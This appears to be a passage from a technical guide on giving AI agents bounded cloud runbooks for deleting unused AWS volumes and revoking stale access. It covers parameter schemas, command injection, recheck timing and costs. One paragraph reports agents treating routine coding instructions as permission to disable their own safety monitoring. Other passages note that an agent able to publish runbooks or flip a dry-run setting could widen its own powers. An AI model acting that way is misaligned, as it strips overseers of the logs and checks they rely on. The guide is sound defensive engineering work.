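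A waiting period provides some evidence that a disk is unused and gives its owner time to object. The company pays for storage during the wait and for the snapshot afterwards. The evidence is weakest for data that people rarely need. A disk that the accountants attach once a year would count as unused under the 32-day test for most of the year, and if it were wrongly deleted, the data could be recovered only from the snapshot. Finding the right snapshot has been easier since February 2026, when AWS began labelling each snapshot that Compute Optimizer makes before a deletion with the identifier of the event that created it (AWS, 2026).

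Some automation uses a much weaker test. AWS's *Delete unused Amazon Elastic Block Store (Amazon EBS) volumes* describes a configuration rule that classes any volume in the "available" state, meaning it isn't attached to anything, as unused. The rule's finding automatically starts the deletion runbook, which takes a snapshot only if the customer has configured it to. The rule can't distinguish a volume an engineer detached an hour ago for repairs from one a team abandoned last year.

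The best policy for a catalogue is to allow deletion of one volume at a time, after a waiting period and with a snapshot step that the agent can't turn off. The runbook should require approval for each run at first, then receive standing approval after a few dozen correct runs. AWS similarly advises customers to try actions individually before they set up rules. People should carry out deletions that leave no copy, or at least approve each one.

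AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the company's conference in December 2026 that approving agents' actions one by one limits their usefulness, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. That is a fair complaint about 200 similar deletions a month, but a weak one about a monthly database migration that could take down the whole application.

### Operations on the safeguards

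A team should exclude changes to permissions, logs, monitoring or the catalogue before it scores anything, because the scores are misleading for operations that affect the safeguards themselves. Switching off a log permanently loses the entries that the system would have written, which might have revealed the next wrong deletion, yet the operation can look harmless because it stops no service and takes a minute to reverse. Every standing approval assumes that someone will notice a wrong run and be able to undo it. Changes to the safeguards can make that assumption false for all the other runbooks at once.

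An agent can make such a change without hostile intentions. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, describes two cases that October in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

The exclusion should also cover operations on anything the runbooks' checks and undo steps depend on. Examples include changing the environment labels that a deletion runbook checks and deleting the snapshots that make earlier deletions reversible.

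AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* is the standard policy that customers can attach to the role its operations agent uses for approved changes. The text that Takayama reproduces excludes services that manage identities and credentials, apart from a few read-only operations, but permits everything else, including logging and monitoring services. The agent's separate list of supported operations may still block changes to logging and monitoring services, but a customer who wants to be sure those changes are blocked should write a narrower policy.

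Excluding permission changes has a drawback, because some faults are themselves permission problems. In one of Takayama's tests, he deleted a firewall rule that an application needed to reach its database. The agent investigated and included restoring the rule in its plan, but it couldn't do so because adding firewall rules wasn't among its supported operations. In a real outage, the application would have stayed down until a person restored the rule.

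Revoking stale access needs an exception because it changes permissions. A runbook that disables one employee's unused access key can qualify for standing approval because it reduces access and an administrator can re-enable the key. This applies only if the runbook can't touch emergency accounts or the identities used by the agent, the runbooks, the approvers and the auditors. The runbook should disable a particular credential or remove a particular grant, rather than remove a policy, because removing a policy that contains an explicit denial can widen an account's access.

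Letting an agent publish runbooks to the catalogue is never safe, because the agent could then give itself any operation that the team had excluded. It can still usefully draft new runbooks for people to review.

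## Defining the parameters and the checks on them

A runbook's author declares which values an agent may supply, and a program must turn that declaration into the tool description the agent reads.

### From the runbook to the agent's tool

In Systems Manager, the author might declare the volume's identifier like this:

```yaml
parameters:
  VolumeId:
    type: String
    description: (Required) The volume to delete.
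    allowedPattern: '^vol-([0-9a-f]{8}|[0-9a-f]{17})$'
```

The MCP server would then offer the agent this tool:

```json
{ "name": "delete_unused_volume",
  "description": "Snapshots and deletes one staging volume that has been detached for at least 30 days.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^vol-([0-9a-f]{8}|[0-9a-f]{17})$" } },
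    "required": ["volume_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false } }
```

The pattern accepts 8 characters as well as 17 because AWS's older identifiers are shorter, and the oldest disks are often the ones people have forgotten. Setting `additionalProperties` to false makes any call with an extra parameter invalid.

The server needs a separate tool, with its own schema, for each runbook because AWS's general request for starting one doesn't show an agent what that particular runbook accepts. AWS's *StartAutomationExecution* defines the parameters only as a map from names to lists of strings, though AWS still checks the values against the runbook's declaration.

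Generating the schema from the runbook is safer than writing it by hand, but the description also needs checking. For example, a document in AWS's *Schemas, features, and examples* describes the maximum timeout as 172,800 seconds, but its pattern lists values only up to 28,800. An agent that relied on the description could choose a timeout outside the listed range.

Some model providers enforce the schema while the model is writing its answer, but the server should check every value again. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model to output that fits the schema, but its promise that developers won't need to validate calls is too broad. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the setting doesn't support numerical limits or maximum lengths, a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, and an answer that reaches the length limit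 may be incomplete. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, so a larger catalogue can't use the setting for every runbook at once.

If a value fails the server's check, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends returning the error to the model so that it can correct the value and try again. This works well for a badly formatted date but is risky for a deletion, because an agent told that a volume doesn't exist may guess the identifier of one that does. After a few such rejections, the server should stop accepting deletions for that task and refer it to the engineer.

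### Form, reference and truth

A value can be wrong at three levels, and each needs a different check.

| Level | What the check establishes | Example of a value that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The value has the right type and pattern, or is on the permitted list | `old-test-disk` | It is a name, not an identifier |
| Reference | The volume exists in this account and environment | `vol-0a1b2c3d4e5f67891` | The volume is in production |
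| Truth | The volume really is unused | `vol-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890` | It has been detached for 41 days, but a team needs it for a yearly test |

A schema can check only the form of a tool call. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies wrong tool calls by where software can detect them. A list of the tools and their schemas is enough to catch an invented tool name, a missing argument or a value of the wrong type. But if a model confuses two tools and the arguments happen to fit the wrong one, the call still passes validation. So does a call with a well-formed identifier for the wrong disk.

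Experiments suggest that wrong values are also harder for agents to notice than wrong tools. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), most cases involving faulty parameters cut task success by more than 12%, compared with less than 8% for choosing the wrong tool. Agents often recovered from a wrong tool, but tended to trust the result of a call with a wrong value. Larger models were much better at filling in every parameter, but barely better at choosing the right value. The models tested are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

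*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared written documentation with formal schemas. The schemas reduced calls that broke the interface's rules, but not valid calls that were mistaken. The evidence is weak because the study tested one locally run model, which completed none of the tasks under any condition.

A wrong value in a read-only tool can also lead to a wrong deletion. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent running Qwen3-32B that had to report on defects at a factory's bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the agent made up a different one, so the query returned no rows and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls and unrestricted text parameters, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

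If an agent investigating a disk asks for recent activity on a volume that doesn't exist and gets an empty list, it may conclude that the real volume is unused. Tools that read data should therefore return an error for an unknown identifier, so that an empty result always means that a real resource had no activity.

The runbook can check the reference by looking up the volume in AWS and confirming its account, region and environment label. Systems Manager has special parameter types for servers, storage buckets and roles, which make the console show a person a list of matching resources. It has no such type for volumes, and an agent doesn't see the console's list.

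A server can get a similar result by putting the identifiers of the six eligible volumes into the tool's schema as a fixed list. In strict mode, the model can only return an identifier from that list. It can still choose the wrong one, and the list may be out of date by the time the model answers. Each new list also changes the schema, which Anthropic has to compile again before the model can use it. This approach suits a few dozen volumes better than several thousand.

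The runbook can only check indirectly whether a disk is unneeded, using a rule such as 30 days without an attachment and no label marking the disk to be kept. A team that needs the disk once a year has to add that label, or somebody has to ask the team whether it still needs the disk.

### The fields in Systems Manager

AWS's *Data elements and parameters* lists the fields a runbook author can use to restrict a parameter. Most of these fields have an equivalent in JSON Schema, the language used to write the tool description, but a model provider may not enforce the equivalent.

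| Systems Manager field | Effect | JSON Schema equivalent | Enforced in Anthropic's strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type` | Sets the kind of value, such as String, Integer or Boolean | `type` | Yes |
| `default` | Supplies a value when the caller gives none | `default` | Not a restriction |
| `allowedValues` | Accepts only values from a fixed list | `enum` | Yes, apart from capitalisation |
| `allowedPattern` | Accepts only text of a certain form | `pattern` | Simple patterns only |
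| `minChars`, `maxChars` | Limit the length of the text | `minLength`, `maxLength` | No |
| `minItems`, `maxItems` | Limit the number of items in a list | `minItems`, `maxItems` | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| `interpolationType` | Determines how a value reaches a command | None | Not applicable |

An AWS Automation run doesn't start if a parameter value fails `allowedValues` or `allowedPattern`. However, AWS usually lets an author save a runbook that passes a value of the wrong type to a step, such as text where the step needs a whole number, and the run fails only when it reaches that step. Earlier steps may already have changed something by then, so the author should test every step before asking for approval.

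A parameter that names a target should have no default, because an agent that omits the value would change whatever target the default names. Defaults can also come from Parameter Store, an AWS service for storing settings, in which case anyone who can edit the stored setting can change what the runbook does without editing the runbook.

### Passing a value to a command

The volume runbook sends the identifier to AWS as one field of an API request. Other runbooks must run a command on a server, for example to restart a program. Systems Manager does this with Run Command, which uses a related type of file called a Command document. The SSM Agent, an ordinary Amazon program installed on each server, carries out the document's steps.

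By default, Systems Manager inserts the parameter's value into the text of the command. The server's shell, the program that interprets the command, processes the caller's characters the same way as the author's, so punctuation in the value can change what the command does. This weakness is known as command injection.

In August 2025, AWS's *Systems Manager Run Command now supports interpolating parameters into environment variables* (2025) announced a defence. If the author sets `interpolationType` to `ENV_VAR`, the SSM Agent puts the value into an environment variable, a named piece of text that the command can read. The shell then treats the value as literal text. A document for restarting a program could use it like this:

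```yaml
schemaVersion: '2.2'
parameters:
  ServiceName:
    type: String
    interpolationType: ENV_VAR
    allowedPattern: '^[a-z][a-z0-9-]{0,39}$'
mainSteps:
  - action: aws:runShellScript
    name: restartService
    inputs:
      runCommand:
        - systemctl restart "$SSM_ServiceName"
```

If the team knows which programs the agent may restart, `allowedValues` with their names is safer than a pattern.

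The feature works only in Command documents that use version 2.2 of the file format, on servers with SSM Agent 3.3.2746.0 or later. Automation runbooks use version 0.3, so the author has to set the field in the Command document that the runbook calls. For steps that run a Python script, authors should pass the values separately from the code, in a field called `InputPayload`, as AWS's sample runbook does.

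Several weaknesses remain even in a Command document:

- **Older software.** AWS warns that earlier versions of the SSM Agent ignore the setting and insert the raw text. AWS's suggested workaround for them inserts it too, which leaves the pattern as the main defence. One of AWS's examples uses a pattern that excludes only double quotation marks, which is too loose. A short list of permitted characters is better.
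- **Missing quotation marks.** The script must put the variable in quotation marks, as the example above does. AWS's *Troubleshooting parameter handling issues* also shows how to repeat the pattern check inside the script.
- **Scripts that execute their input.** AWS notes that the setting can't help if the script itself treats the value as code, for instance with the shell's `eval` command.

### A command as a parameter

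Amazon's `AWS-RunShellScript` document takes a parameter called `commands`, a list of one or more strings. The printed version has no pattern or list of permitted values for it. An agent that can start this document can run any command on the servers it may target, and can use any cloud permissions that a command can obtain from the server. Approving the document for an agent therefore amounts to granting free-form access, even though it has a name, a version and declared parameters. Setting `interpolationType` wouldn't help, because the document exists to execute the text it receives.

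Parameters with less obvious names can have the same problem. A sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification takes a `region` and a `query`, and runs the query on a database. An author could limit the region to a fixed list, but the query could still read or delete whatever the tool's database account permits. The same is true of a parameter that accepts extra command-line options, the address of a script, an IAM policy or the name of another runbook: its value can introduce new operations. Reviewers should reject any parameter whose value can add an unreviewed operation.

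Some MCP servers let the agent submit a whole procedure. Rundeck, a product for running stored jobs, has one that lets an assistant start existing jobs and write and import new ones. The assistant can validate a new job against Rundeck's schema before importing it, but this checks only the job's form. The server can also change the policies that control access to jobs. An organisation that wants a fixed catalogue has to give the server an access token without permission to import jobs or change these policies.

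Red Hat's *Deploy Ansible MCP server on Ansible Automation Platform* describes a more cautious setup for a similar product, in which the server is read-only unless an administrator allows changes. The server also groups its tools so that a team can connect an agent to job management but not user management. Red Hat warns that models can misinterpret requests or invent commands. Each stored job therefore needs narrow parameters, even when only the job tools are connected.

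### Naming the target

A runbook can take the identifier of one resource, accept a filter such as a label, or work out the list of targets itself. The hypothetical company described earlier has 40 staging volumes. Fifteen are detached, six of them for at least 30 days. Suppose an engineer wants to delete just one of those six.

With an explicit identifier, a mistake affects one volume. The runbook's checks would stop most random mistakes, because only 6 of the company's 200 volumes pass them. But an agent's mistakes are unlikely to be random. It will probably confuse the intended volume with another that also looks abandoned, and that one is more likely than a random volume to pass the checks.

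If the agent instead supplies the label `environment=staging`, the filter matches all 40 volumes. A runbook that enforces the 30-day rule would delete all 6 eligible volumes instead of one. AWS's deletion runbook checks only whether a volume is in use, so it would delete all 15 detached volumes.

In AWS Systems Manager, one request can easily affect more resources than the caller intended. AWS's *Mapping targets for an automation* explains that a request targeting a label shared by 100 volumes starts 100 separate runs. If a custom runbook doesn't specify a resource type, the label selects resources of every type that have it. One of AWS's examples deletes all the snapshots with a certain name, which could be the backups needed to reverse other deletions. A caller can also set how many runs may fail before AWS stops starting new ones, but a run that successfully deletes the wrong volume doesn't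 count as a failure.

When a runbook computes its own list, the agent can't invent an identifier or pick the wrong label. Reviewers can also check the query's results without deleting anything. But a mistake in the query affects every run. Suppose the author tests how long ago each volume was created instead of how long it has been detached, and all 15 detached volumes are more than 30 days old. The first nightly run deletes 9 volumes too early. If engineers then detach one old volume a day and nobody notices the mistake for three weeks, the number deleted too early reaches 29. A precondition that reuses the same query won't prevent any of these deletions.

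An explicit identifier is the best choice for deletions requested by an agent. The agent can use a filter in a read-only search, show the engineer the matching volumes, and then start one run for each volume the engineer wants removed. The runbook applies its own rule to each one, so a wrong deletion happens only if the wrong volume is chosen and it also passes the checks. A computed list is better for a nightly clean-up with no agent involved, as long as the runbook limits the number of deletions and people check the first few lists.

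Runbooks should avoid requiring input they can look up. Disabling an access key in IAM requires the key's ID and its user's name. The runbook can use the ID to look up the user in IAM, so the agent only needs to supply the ID. If the agent supplied both, it could combine one employee's key with another's name.

### Values the agent should not control

Some values determine how safe the runbook is, and the agent should not be able to change them.

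| Value | What could go wrong if it were a parameter | Where to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The agent sets it to zero days and deletes a disk detached this morning | In the runbook |
| Cap on the number of deletions | The agent raises it to fit a long list | In the runbook or the server that starts it |
| Exemptions | The agent leaves out a protected disk | In labels or a list that the agent can't edit |
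| Execution role | The agent chooses a role with wider permissions | In the runbook |

A safe default isn't enough for these parameters. If the waiting period defaults to 30 days, the agent can still send a different number. When teams need different periods, the runbook's author can offer a fixed list, such as 30, 60 or 90 days. Reviewers who give the runbook standing approval should then judge it with the 30-day period, the riskiest of the three.

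AWS's deletion runbook doesn't follow this advice. Its role is a required parameter, so the caller chooses which identity performs the deletion, subject to the caller's own permissions.

Removing these values from the runbook's parameters isn't enough, because the request that starts a run has its own settings. According to AWS, the caller can supply target filters, list up to 100 locations, including other accounts and regions, and name the role to use there. The MCP server should accept only the volume's identifier and fill in everything else. This works only if the agent can't send the start request directly.

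### Testing again at the moment of change

A volume that was unused when the agent looked may be in use by the time the runbook deletes it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. AWS's deletion runbook has a gap between the check and the deletion. Its first step confirms that the volume isn't in use, but if the caller asked for a snapshot, the runbook waits for the snapshot to finish before deleting the volume.

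Suppose the check passes at 14:00 and the snapshot takes 40 minutes. At 14:10 an engineer attaches the volume, saves a new file to it and detaches it at 14:30. At 14:40 the runbook deletes the volume. AWS would have refused to delete an attached volume, but this one is now detached, so the deletion succeeds. The new file is lost because the snapshot contains the disk as it was at 14:00.

A second test after the snapshot would have prevented this, provided it repeated the whole rule and didn't just check that the volume was detached. At 14:40 the volume had been detached for only 10 minutes, and the rule requires 30 days.

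Per-run approval can make the gap between collecting evidence and acting on it much longer. If the agent collects its evidence on Friday and a manager approves the deletion on Monday, the evidence is three days old. The manager can decide whether the deletion is a good idea, but the runbook still has to test the live system after the approval.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem in AI agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happen together. With all three defences, the share of the agents' runs that contained the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one other paper on the subject, which reported the same flaw in ten open-source agents that use web browsers, because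 a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

These results don't measure how well a runbook would perform. A runbook resembles the fused tools, but its author can also make the second test mandatory, place it immediately before the deletion and stop the run if the test fails or can't finish.

Even then, a volume's state can change between the last test and the deletion. AWS can check whether the volume is attached and has the staging label as part of the deletion request, but it can't check the 30-day rule. So the runbook could still delete a volume that someone attached and detached after the last test. This gap matters less when the runbook disables an access key, because that is easy to reverse.

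## Two runbooks in full: deleting unused volumes and revoking unused access

Suppose a company has 312 staging volumes of 100 GB each that no server has used for at least 30 days. If an agent started a separate run for each volume, there would be too many runs for anyone to follow. The deletion runbook therefore takes up to 25 volume identifiers at a time, all from a list that a separate dry run has produced. The time limits and caps in the pseudocode below are only examples, and a real team would set its own.

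### Deleting unused volumes

```
RUNBOOK list_unused_volumes                 dry run: deletes nothing
  Parameters: none

  1. Read every staging volume that is not attached to a server.
  2. Find when each one was last detached. If the log has no detachment,
     use the creation date. Keep volumes where that date is 30 or more days ago.
     STOP if the log search fails or returns no events at all.
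  3. Drop volumes labelled keep=true.
  4. Save the list with each volume's size, owner, last use and monthly cost.
     STOP if it is more than twice as long as last month's.
  5. Email each owner. Send volumes with no known owner to the platform team.

RUNBOOK delete_listed_volumes
  Parameters: volume_ids     1 to 25 identifiers, no repeats

Before starting
    - A person has approved these identifiers.
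    - Every owner has had 14 days' notice.
    - The last batch ran at least 7 days ago.
    - Nobody has an open complaint about an earlier deletion.
    STOP if any of these is false.

For each volume
    1. Check that it is on the list, is in staging, has been detached for 30 days
       and has no keep label. If it fails any of these checks, SKIP it and record why.
    2. Take a snapshot labelled with the volume's identifier and the run's number.
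    3. Wait for AWS to mark the snapshot complete. Check its source and size.
       STOP if it fails or takes more than 6 hours.
    4. Repeat the checks in step 1. If the volume now fails, SKIP it.
    5. Delete the volume.
    6. Check that the volume is gone and the snapshot still exists. STOP if not.

  Undo: restore_volume(volume_id)
    Create a volume from the snapshot, copy the old labels to it
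    and report the new identifier.
```

If a volume fails its test, perhaps because an engineer has reattached it, the runbook skips it and continues, since the others may still be fine. If a snapshot fails, the runbook stops, because the problem may be with the whole account or the storage service and could affect the next volume too.

AWS published a method for finding out how long a volume has been detached. A small program searches CloudTrail, the log of API requests, for the volume's last detachment. The log goes back only 90 days, so a team that wanted a longer waiting period would have to store the events itself. If the log shows no detachment for a detached volume, either somebody detached it more than 90 days ago or no server ever used it, and its creation date shows whether it is new. But if the search fails, a two-year-old volume that was in use until yesterday would also seem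 to have no recorded detachment, and its creation date would make it look long unused. So step 2 of the dry run stops when the log returns nothing.

The execution role needs permission to create snapshots and delete volumes, but it shouldn't be able to delete snapshots. AWS's list of permissions for its deletion runbook also leaves out snapshot deletion, although one step deletes a failed snapshot.

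Undoing a deletion restores the data to a new volume with a new identifier, so someone has to correct any script or configuration file that uses the old identifier. Compute Optimizer's rollback works the same way, and AWS warns that the rollback fails if anyone has deleted the original snapshot.

A snapshot also misses anything written to the disk after the snapshot began. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a second recovery method that avoids this loss. The Recycle Bin keeps a deleted volume for a period the customer chooses, and a recovered volume has all its data and labels. However, it keeps only volumes that match a retention rule when they are deleted, and the first rule in a region may not work immediately, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. If no active rule matches, the deletion is permanent. The team should therefore delete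 and recover a test volume before the first batch. It should also make sure that step 6 doesn't wait for AWS's volume-deletion event, which AWS sends only when the volume leaves the bin.

### What the company saves

The company's disks are a type called gp3, which costs $0.08 per gigabyte a month in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Comparing Amazon EBS volume types gp2 and gp3*. AWS's *Pricing and billing for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots* lists ordinary snapshots at $0.05 per gigabyte a month and archived ones at $0.0125. The archive is for copies that people rarely need.

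| Where the data is | Price per GB a month | One 100 GB disk | All 312 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the volume, or in the Recycle Bin | $0.08 | $8.00 | $2,496 |
| In a standard snapshot | $0.05 | $5.00 | $1,560 |
| In an archived snapshot | $0.0125 | $1.25 | $390 |

If the volumes are full, replacing them with standard snapshots saves $936 a month, well under half of what the volumes cost. AWS charges for a gp3 volume's whole size even if it is empty, but a snapshot contains only the blocks that hold data, as AWS re:Post's *How am I billed for my Amazon EBS snapshots?* explains. If the volumes are half full, the snapshots cost $780 a month and the saving rises to $1,716. AWS's *Amazon EBS General Purpose Volumes* describes a newer type, gp3a, which is billed only for stored data, so deleting a half-empty gp3a volume would save less than its size suggests.

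A team may use a disk only once a year, so the company should keep the snapshots for at least 13 months. Over that time, the 312 full disks would cost $32,448 if kept as disks and $20,280 if stored as standard snapshots. Moving each snapshot to the archive after three months would cut the total to $8,580. Retrieving a 100 GB snapshot from the archive costs $3, and AWS charges for at least 90 days of archive storage even if the customer deletes the snapshot sooner.

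After 13 months, the company can save the rest of the storage cost by deleting the snapshots. This removes the last copy of the data, so it needs its own runbook and a person's approval. A deleted volume in the Recycle Bin costs as much as a live one, but short periods are affordable, with a batch of 25 volumes costing about $47 to hold for a week.

### The disks that someone still needs

Nobody knows in advance how many of the 312 disks are still needed. One sample rule in Cloud Custodian's *EBS*, a page of documentation for an open-source tool that applies clean-up rules, has a comment that disks left behind by deleted servers appear to be garbage "99% of the time". That is an impression, not a measurement, but it gives a figure to work with. If 1% are still needed, the runbook will wrongly delete about three of the 312. If those disks are scattered at random, a batch of 25 contains at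 least one of them with probability

$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$

or 22%. The probability that the whole list contains at least one is 96%. With 5% still needed, the runbook would wrongly delete about 16 disks, and 72% of full batches would contain at least one.

The cap of 25 limits how many disks are deleted before anyone notices a mistake, but only if the batches are far enough apart. It doesn't reduce the total, because thirteen batches delete the same 312 disks as one large run, including the three that someone needs. Suppose the first complaint arrives after 20 days. Daily batches would have finished a week earlier, but weekly batches would have deleted only 75 disks. Spreading the batches over weeks instead of days postpones about $1,080 of savings if the disks are full. The cap is most useful when a fault puts many wrong disks on the list, because the first batch then deletes 25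 disks instead of hundreds.

Waiting keeps some needed disks out of a batch, because a server may use the disk again during the 30 days or its owner may object during the 14 days' notice. If the notices save two of every three needed disks, the expected number of wrong deletions falls from three to one, and the chance that a full batch includes a needed disk falls from 22% to 8%. The notice period postpones about $437 of savings, and it doesn't help if the owner has left the company or ignores the email.

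At the repair times assumed earlier, the snapshot cuts the work of recovering from three wrong deletions from about 1,200 hours to 6, though it doesn't prevent wrong deletions. A team that can adopt only one of these safeguards should choose the snapshot.

The three needed disks might all belong to the finance team rather than being scattered at random. If the agent groups batches by owner, a single batch could contain all three. Grouping by owner is probably still worthwhile, because the approver can then ask one person who knows what the disks are for.

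### Clean-up tools in use

The 30-day rule is older than AI agents. Dice Insights' *Netflix Open-Sources 'Janitor Monkey' AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) reported that Janitor Monkey marked a volume for clean-up after 30 days without an attachment and had deleted more than 5,000 resources of various kinds in a year. Janitor Monkey's replacement, *Swabbie*, marks a resource, notifies the owner and checks the resource again before deleting it.

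The UK Ministry of Justice's *AMI and EBS cleanup* describes a workflow for cleaning up disks and machine images (saved copies from which a company starts new servers) on the ministry's hosting platform. Red Hat, a software company, built a tool called cloud-governance to remove what its large-scale software tests leave behind. Neither needs an AI agent, and both differ from the invented runbook.

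| | Invented runbook | Ministry of Justice | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 30 days detached, with 14 days' notice | Disk at least a month old | 7 days by default |
| Exemptions | Label on the volume | Labels on images and snapshots | Label on any resource |
| Dry run | Always, as a separate runbook | Always, before the live phase | A setting chosen at the start |
| Who can object | Owner and approver | Approvers | Owner |
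| Copy before deletion | Snapshot | None mentioned | None mentioned |

A ministry staff member starts the workflow by entering an application's short name, a list of environments such as development and test, and whether to clean up disks, images or both. The preview lists the candidates in a spreadsheet and deletes nothing. The live phase waits until the approvers for that environment agree, reapplies the same filters, and reports what it deleted and what it skipped. It saves the deletion commands in a file before running them. An agent could start this workflow with few changes to it, because it takes only three parameters and a person sees the names of the disks before any are deleted.

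The filter leaves a lot for approvers to catch, though. By the ministry's description, the one-month threshold applies to the disk's age, so a disk created a year ago and detached this morning would be a candidate for deletion. The labels that protect images and snapshots aren't listed as protecting volumes. If an approver missed such a disk, the workflow would not have taken a snapshot from which to restore it.

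Red Hat's tool takes `dry_run` as a setting, next to the name of the clean-up policy. This is convenient for an engineer, but an agent that controlled the setting could turn a report into a deletion by changing "yes" to "no". In the invented runbook, the dry run is a separate tool, so the company can let an agent list volumes without letting it delete any. A seven-day wait may be enough for disks left over from a test, but it is too short for other disks because their owner could be on holiday all week.

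Cloud Custodian's sample uses three rules. The first labels every detached volume for deletion in 30 days, the second removes the label from any volume that a server is using again, and the third deletes volumes whose deletion date has arrived. The label is the only record of the waiting period, so anyone who can edit labels can shorten it. If an engineer attaches and detaches a volume between two runs of the second rule, the volume keeps its original deletion date.

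AWS Compute Optimizer lets a person apply at most 10 actions at a time by hand, but a scheduled rule with no criteria covers all the recommended actions of the chosen types. Customers can preview what a rule would match, and AWS advises starting with development or test disks on a weekly or monthly schedule.

An agent adds most to this work by finding owners. Red Hat's tool searches CloudTrail for the user who created a resource, looks that person up in the staff directory and sends an email before deleting anything. It can do this because the team named its cloud users after their email addresses. In many companies, a deployment program creates the disks, and the log shows only the program's role. An agent can look beyond the log. For example, it might find a ticket about a database migration in March, see that the engineer who opened it has left, and ask the current head of the engineer's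 team whether the migration is finished.

The agent can then explain each candidate to the approver in a sentence or two and suggest a week that doesn't clash with the annual accounts or a large release. It should include its evidence for who owns each volume, because a confident reply from the wrong person could lead to a wrong deletion. The code determines whether a volume is eligible from the log, the labels and the dates, regardless of the agent's explanations, and it always takes the snapshot.

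### What usage data can and can't reveal about access

Unused access costs nothing to store, but it is a security risk because a thief can use a stolen key long after its owner has forgotten it. The evidence that access is unused usually comes from the provider's records. AWS records when each key was last used and when each user or role last used each service its policies allow. It keeps this information for at least 400 days in most regions, and new activity can take up to four hours to appear.

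These records have several gaps:

- **Reading and writing data.** AWS's action-level records cover management actions, such as creating or deleting a storage bucket. They can't show whether a role still reads the files in it.
- **Passing a role.** AWS doesn't track the permission that lets an identity hand a role to a service, so a role that launches servers every day can appear never to use it.
- **Access from other policies.** A storage bucket can have its own policy that lets a role in. AWS leaves access of this kind out of the role's report.
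- **Failed attempts.** A denied request still counts as an attempt to use the service. A forgotten script that fails every night can make stale access look current.

Google Cloud's records have similar gaps. Its *Overview of role recommendations* warns that the advice on unused permissions does not account for access control lists or Kubernetes's separate permission system.

Rare but legitimate use is a harder problem, because a rule based on recent use would misclassify rarely used roles even with complete records. If auditors use a role on one day a year, or staff use it only in an annual disaster recovery drill, a 90-day rule classes it as unused for about 275 days of the year. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* also gives disaster recovery as an example, and describes how a workflow may fail three weeks after a team removes a permission. Sonrai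 sells a competing product, but Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found that AWS often flags as unused the roles that AWS Control Tower creates for managing accounts, because they are rarely used in normal conditions.

A team can't always lengthen the window. AWS's Security Hub, which checks for unused access at no extra charge, has a fixed window of 90 days, which is also the longest that Google's recommender examines. Security standards recommend a shorter one. Tenable's *2.11 Ensure credentials unused for 45 days or more are disabled* describes a rule from the CIS benchmark, a widely used list of security settings. Under that rule, the auditors' role would look unused for 320 days a year.

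Google tries to anticipate future needs with a machine-learning model that learns which permissions people tend to use together. Google may therefore recommend keeping a permission that a user hasn't used if the user often needs related ones. But to protect customers' privacy, Google drops patterns that are too rare among them, so the model probably never learns about a single company's annual recovery drill.

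The team can meet both needs by using different periods for disabling and deleting access. It disables unused access after 90 days, when the risk of theft matters more than convenience, but deletes it only after 400 days, by which time any yearly task should have run.

### Revoking unused access

```
RUNBOOK list_stale_access                   dry run: changes no access
  Parameters: none

  1. Read when each access key was last used, and when each role
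     last used each service that its policies allow.
     STOP if the records are incomplete.
  2. Keep entries with no use in the last 90 days.
     Drop keys and permissions that are less than 90 days old.
  3. Drop emergency accounts and the identities of the agent,
     the runbooks, the approvers and the auditors.
     Drop identities labelled rare-use, until the date on the label.
  4. Save each remaining entry as a numbered finding and email its owner.

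RUNBOOK disable_stale_access
  Parameters: finding_id

Before starting
    - The owner has had 14 days' notice and has not objected.
    - The key or permission is still unused and not exempt.
    - Two recovery administrators have signed in during the last 30 days.
    STOP if any of these is false.

  1. Save the identity's policies, groups and key status in write-once storage
     in another account. STOP if the copy is incomplete.
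  2. For a key, deactivate it.
     For a permission, attach the ready-made policy that denies that service.
  3. Check the change, then watch the owner's alarms for 24 hours.
     UNDO and STOP if one goes off.

  Undo: reactivate the key, or detach the denial.

RUNBOOK remove_disabled_access
  Parameters: finding_id

Before starting
    - A person has approved this removal.
    - The key or permission has been disabled for at least 310 days.
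    - The log shows no denied attempt to use the permission in that time.
    STOP if any of these is false.

  1. Save the identity's current policies again.
  2. For a key, delete it.
     For a permission, open a pull request that removes the grant.
     Detach the denial only after a person has merged it.
  3. Check that the access is gone and nothing else has changed. STOP if not.

  Undo: issue a new key, or put the saved grant back.
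```

The agent supplies only a finding's number, and the runbook looks up the identity it concerns. It is worth disabling a key in a separate step before deleting it because a deactivated key can be reactivated at once, while a deleted one cannot be recovered, as AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* warns. Keeping a disabled key for 310 days costs nothing in storage fees. The main inconvenience is that each user can have only two keys, so a disabled key takes a slot the owner may want for a new one.

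AWS's ready-made runbook for this task is less cautious. It deactivates unused keys but deletes unused passwords, with no waiting period. The caller can also change the number of days after which a credential counts as unused, which is 90 by default. A team using this runbook would have to lock that number and accept that users whose passwords were deleted would need new ones.

AWS has no setting that temporarily turns off a single permission, so the invented runbook adds a denial, which overrides the existing grant without removing it. AWS's *Remove or deactivate an IAM user* recommends the same method for an employee who is temporarily away, using a policy that denies everything. The denial is also a slightly stricter test than removing the grant, because it also blocks access that comes from a bucket's own policy. It may therefore interrupt work that the usage records missed.

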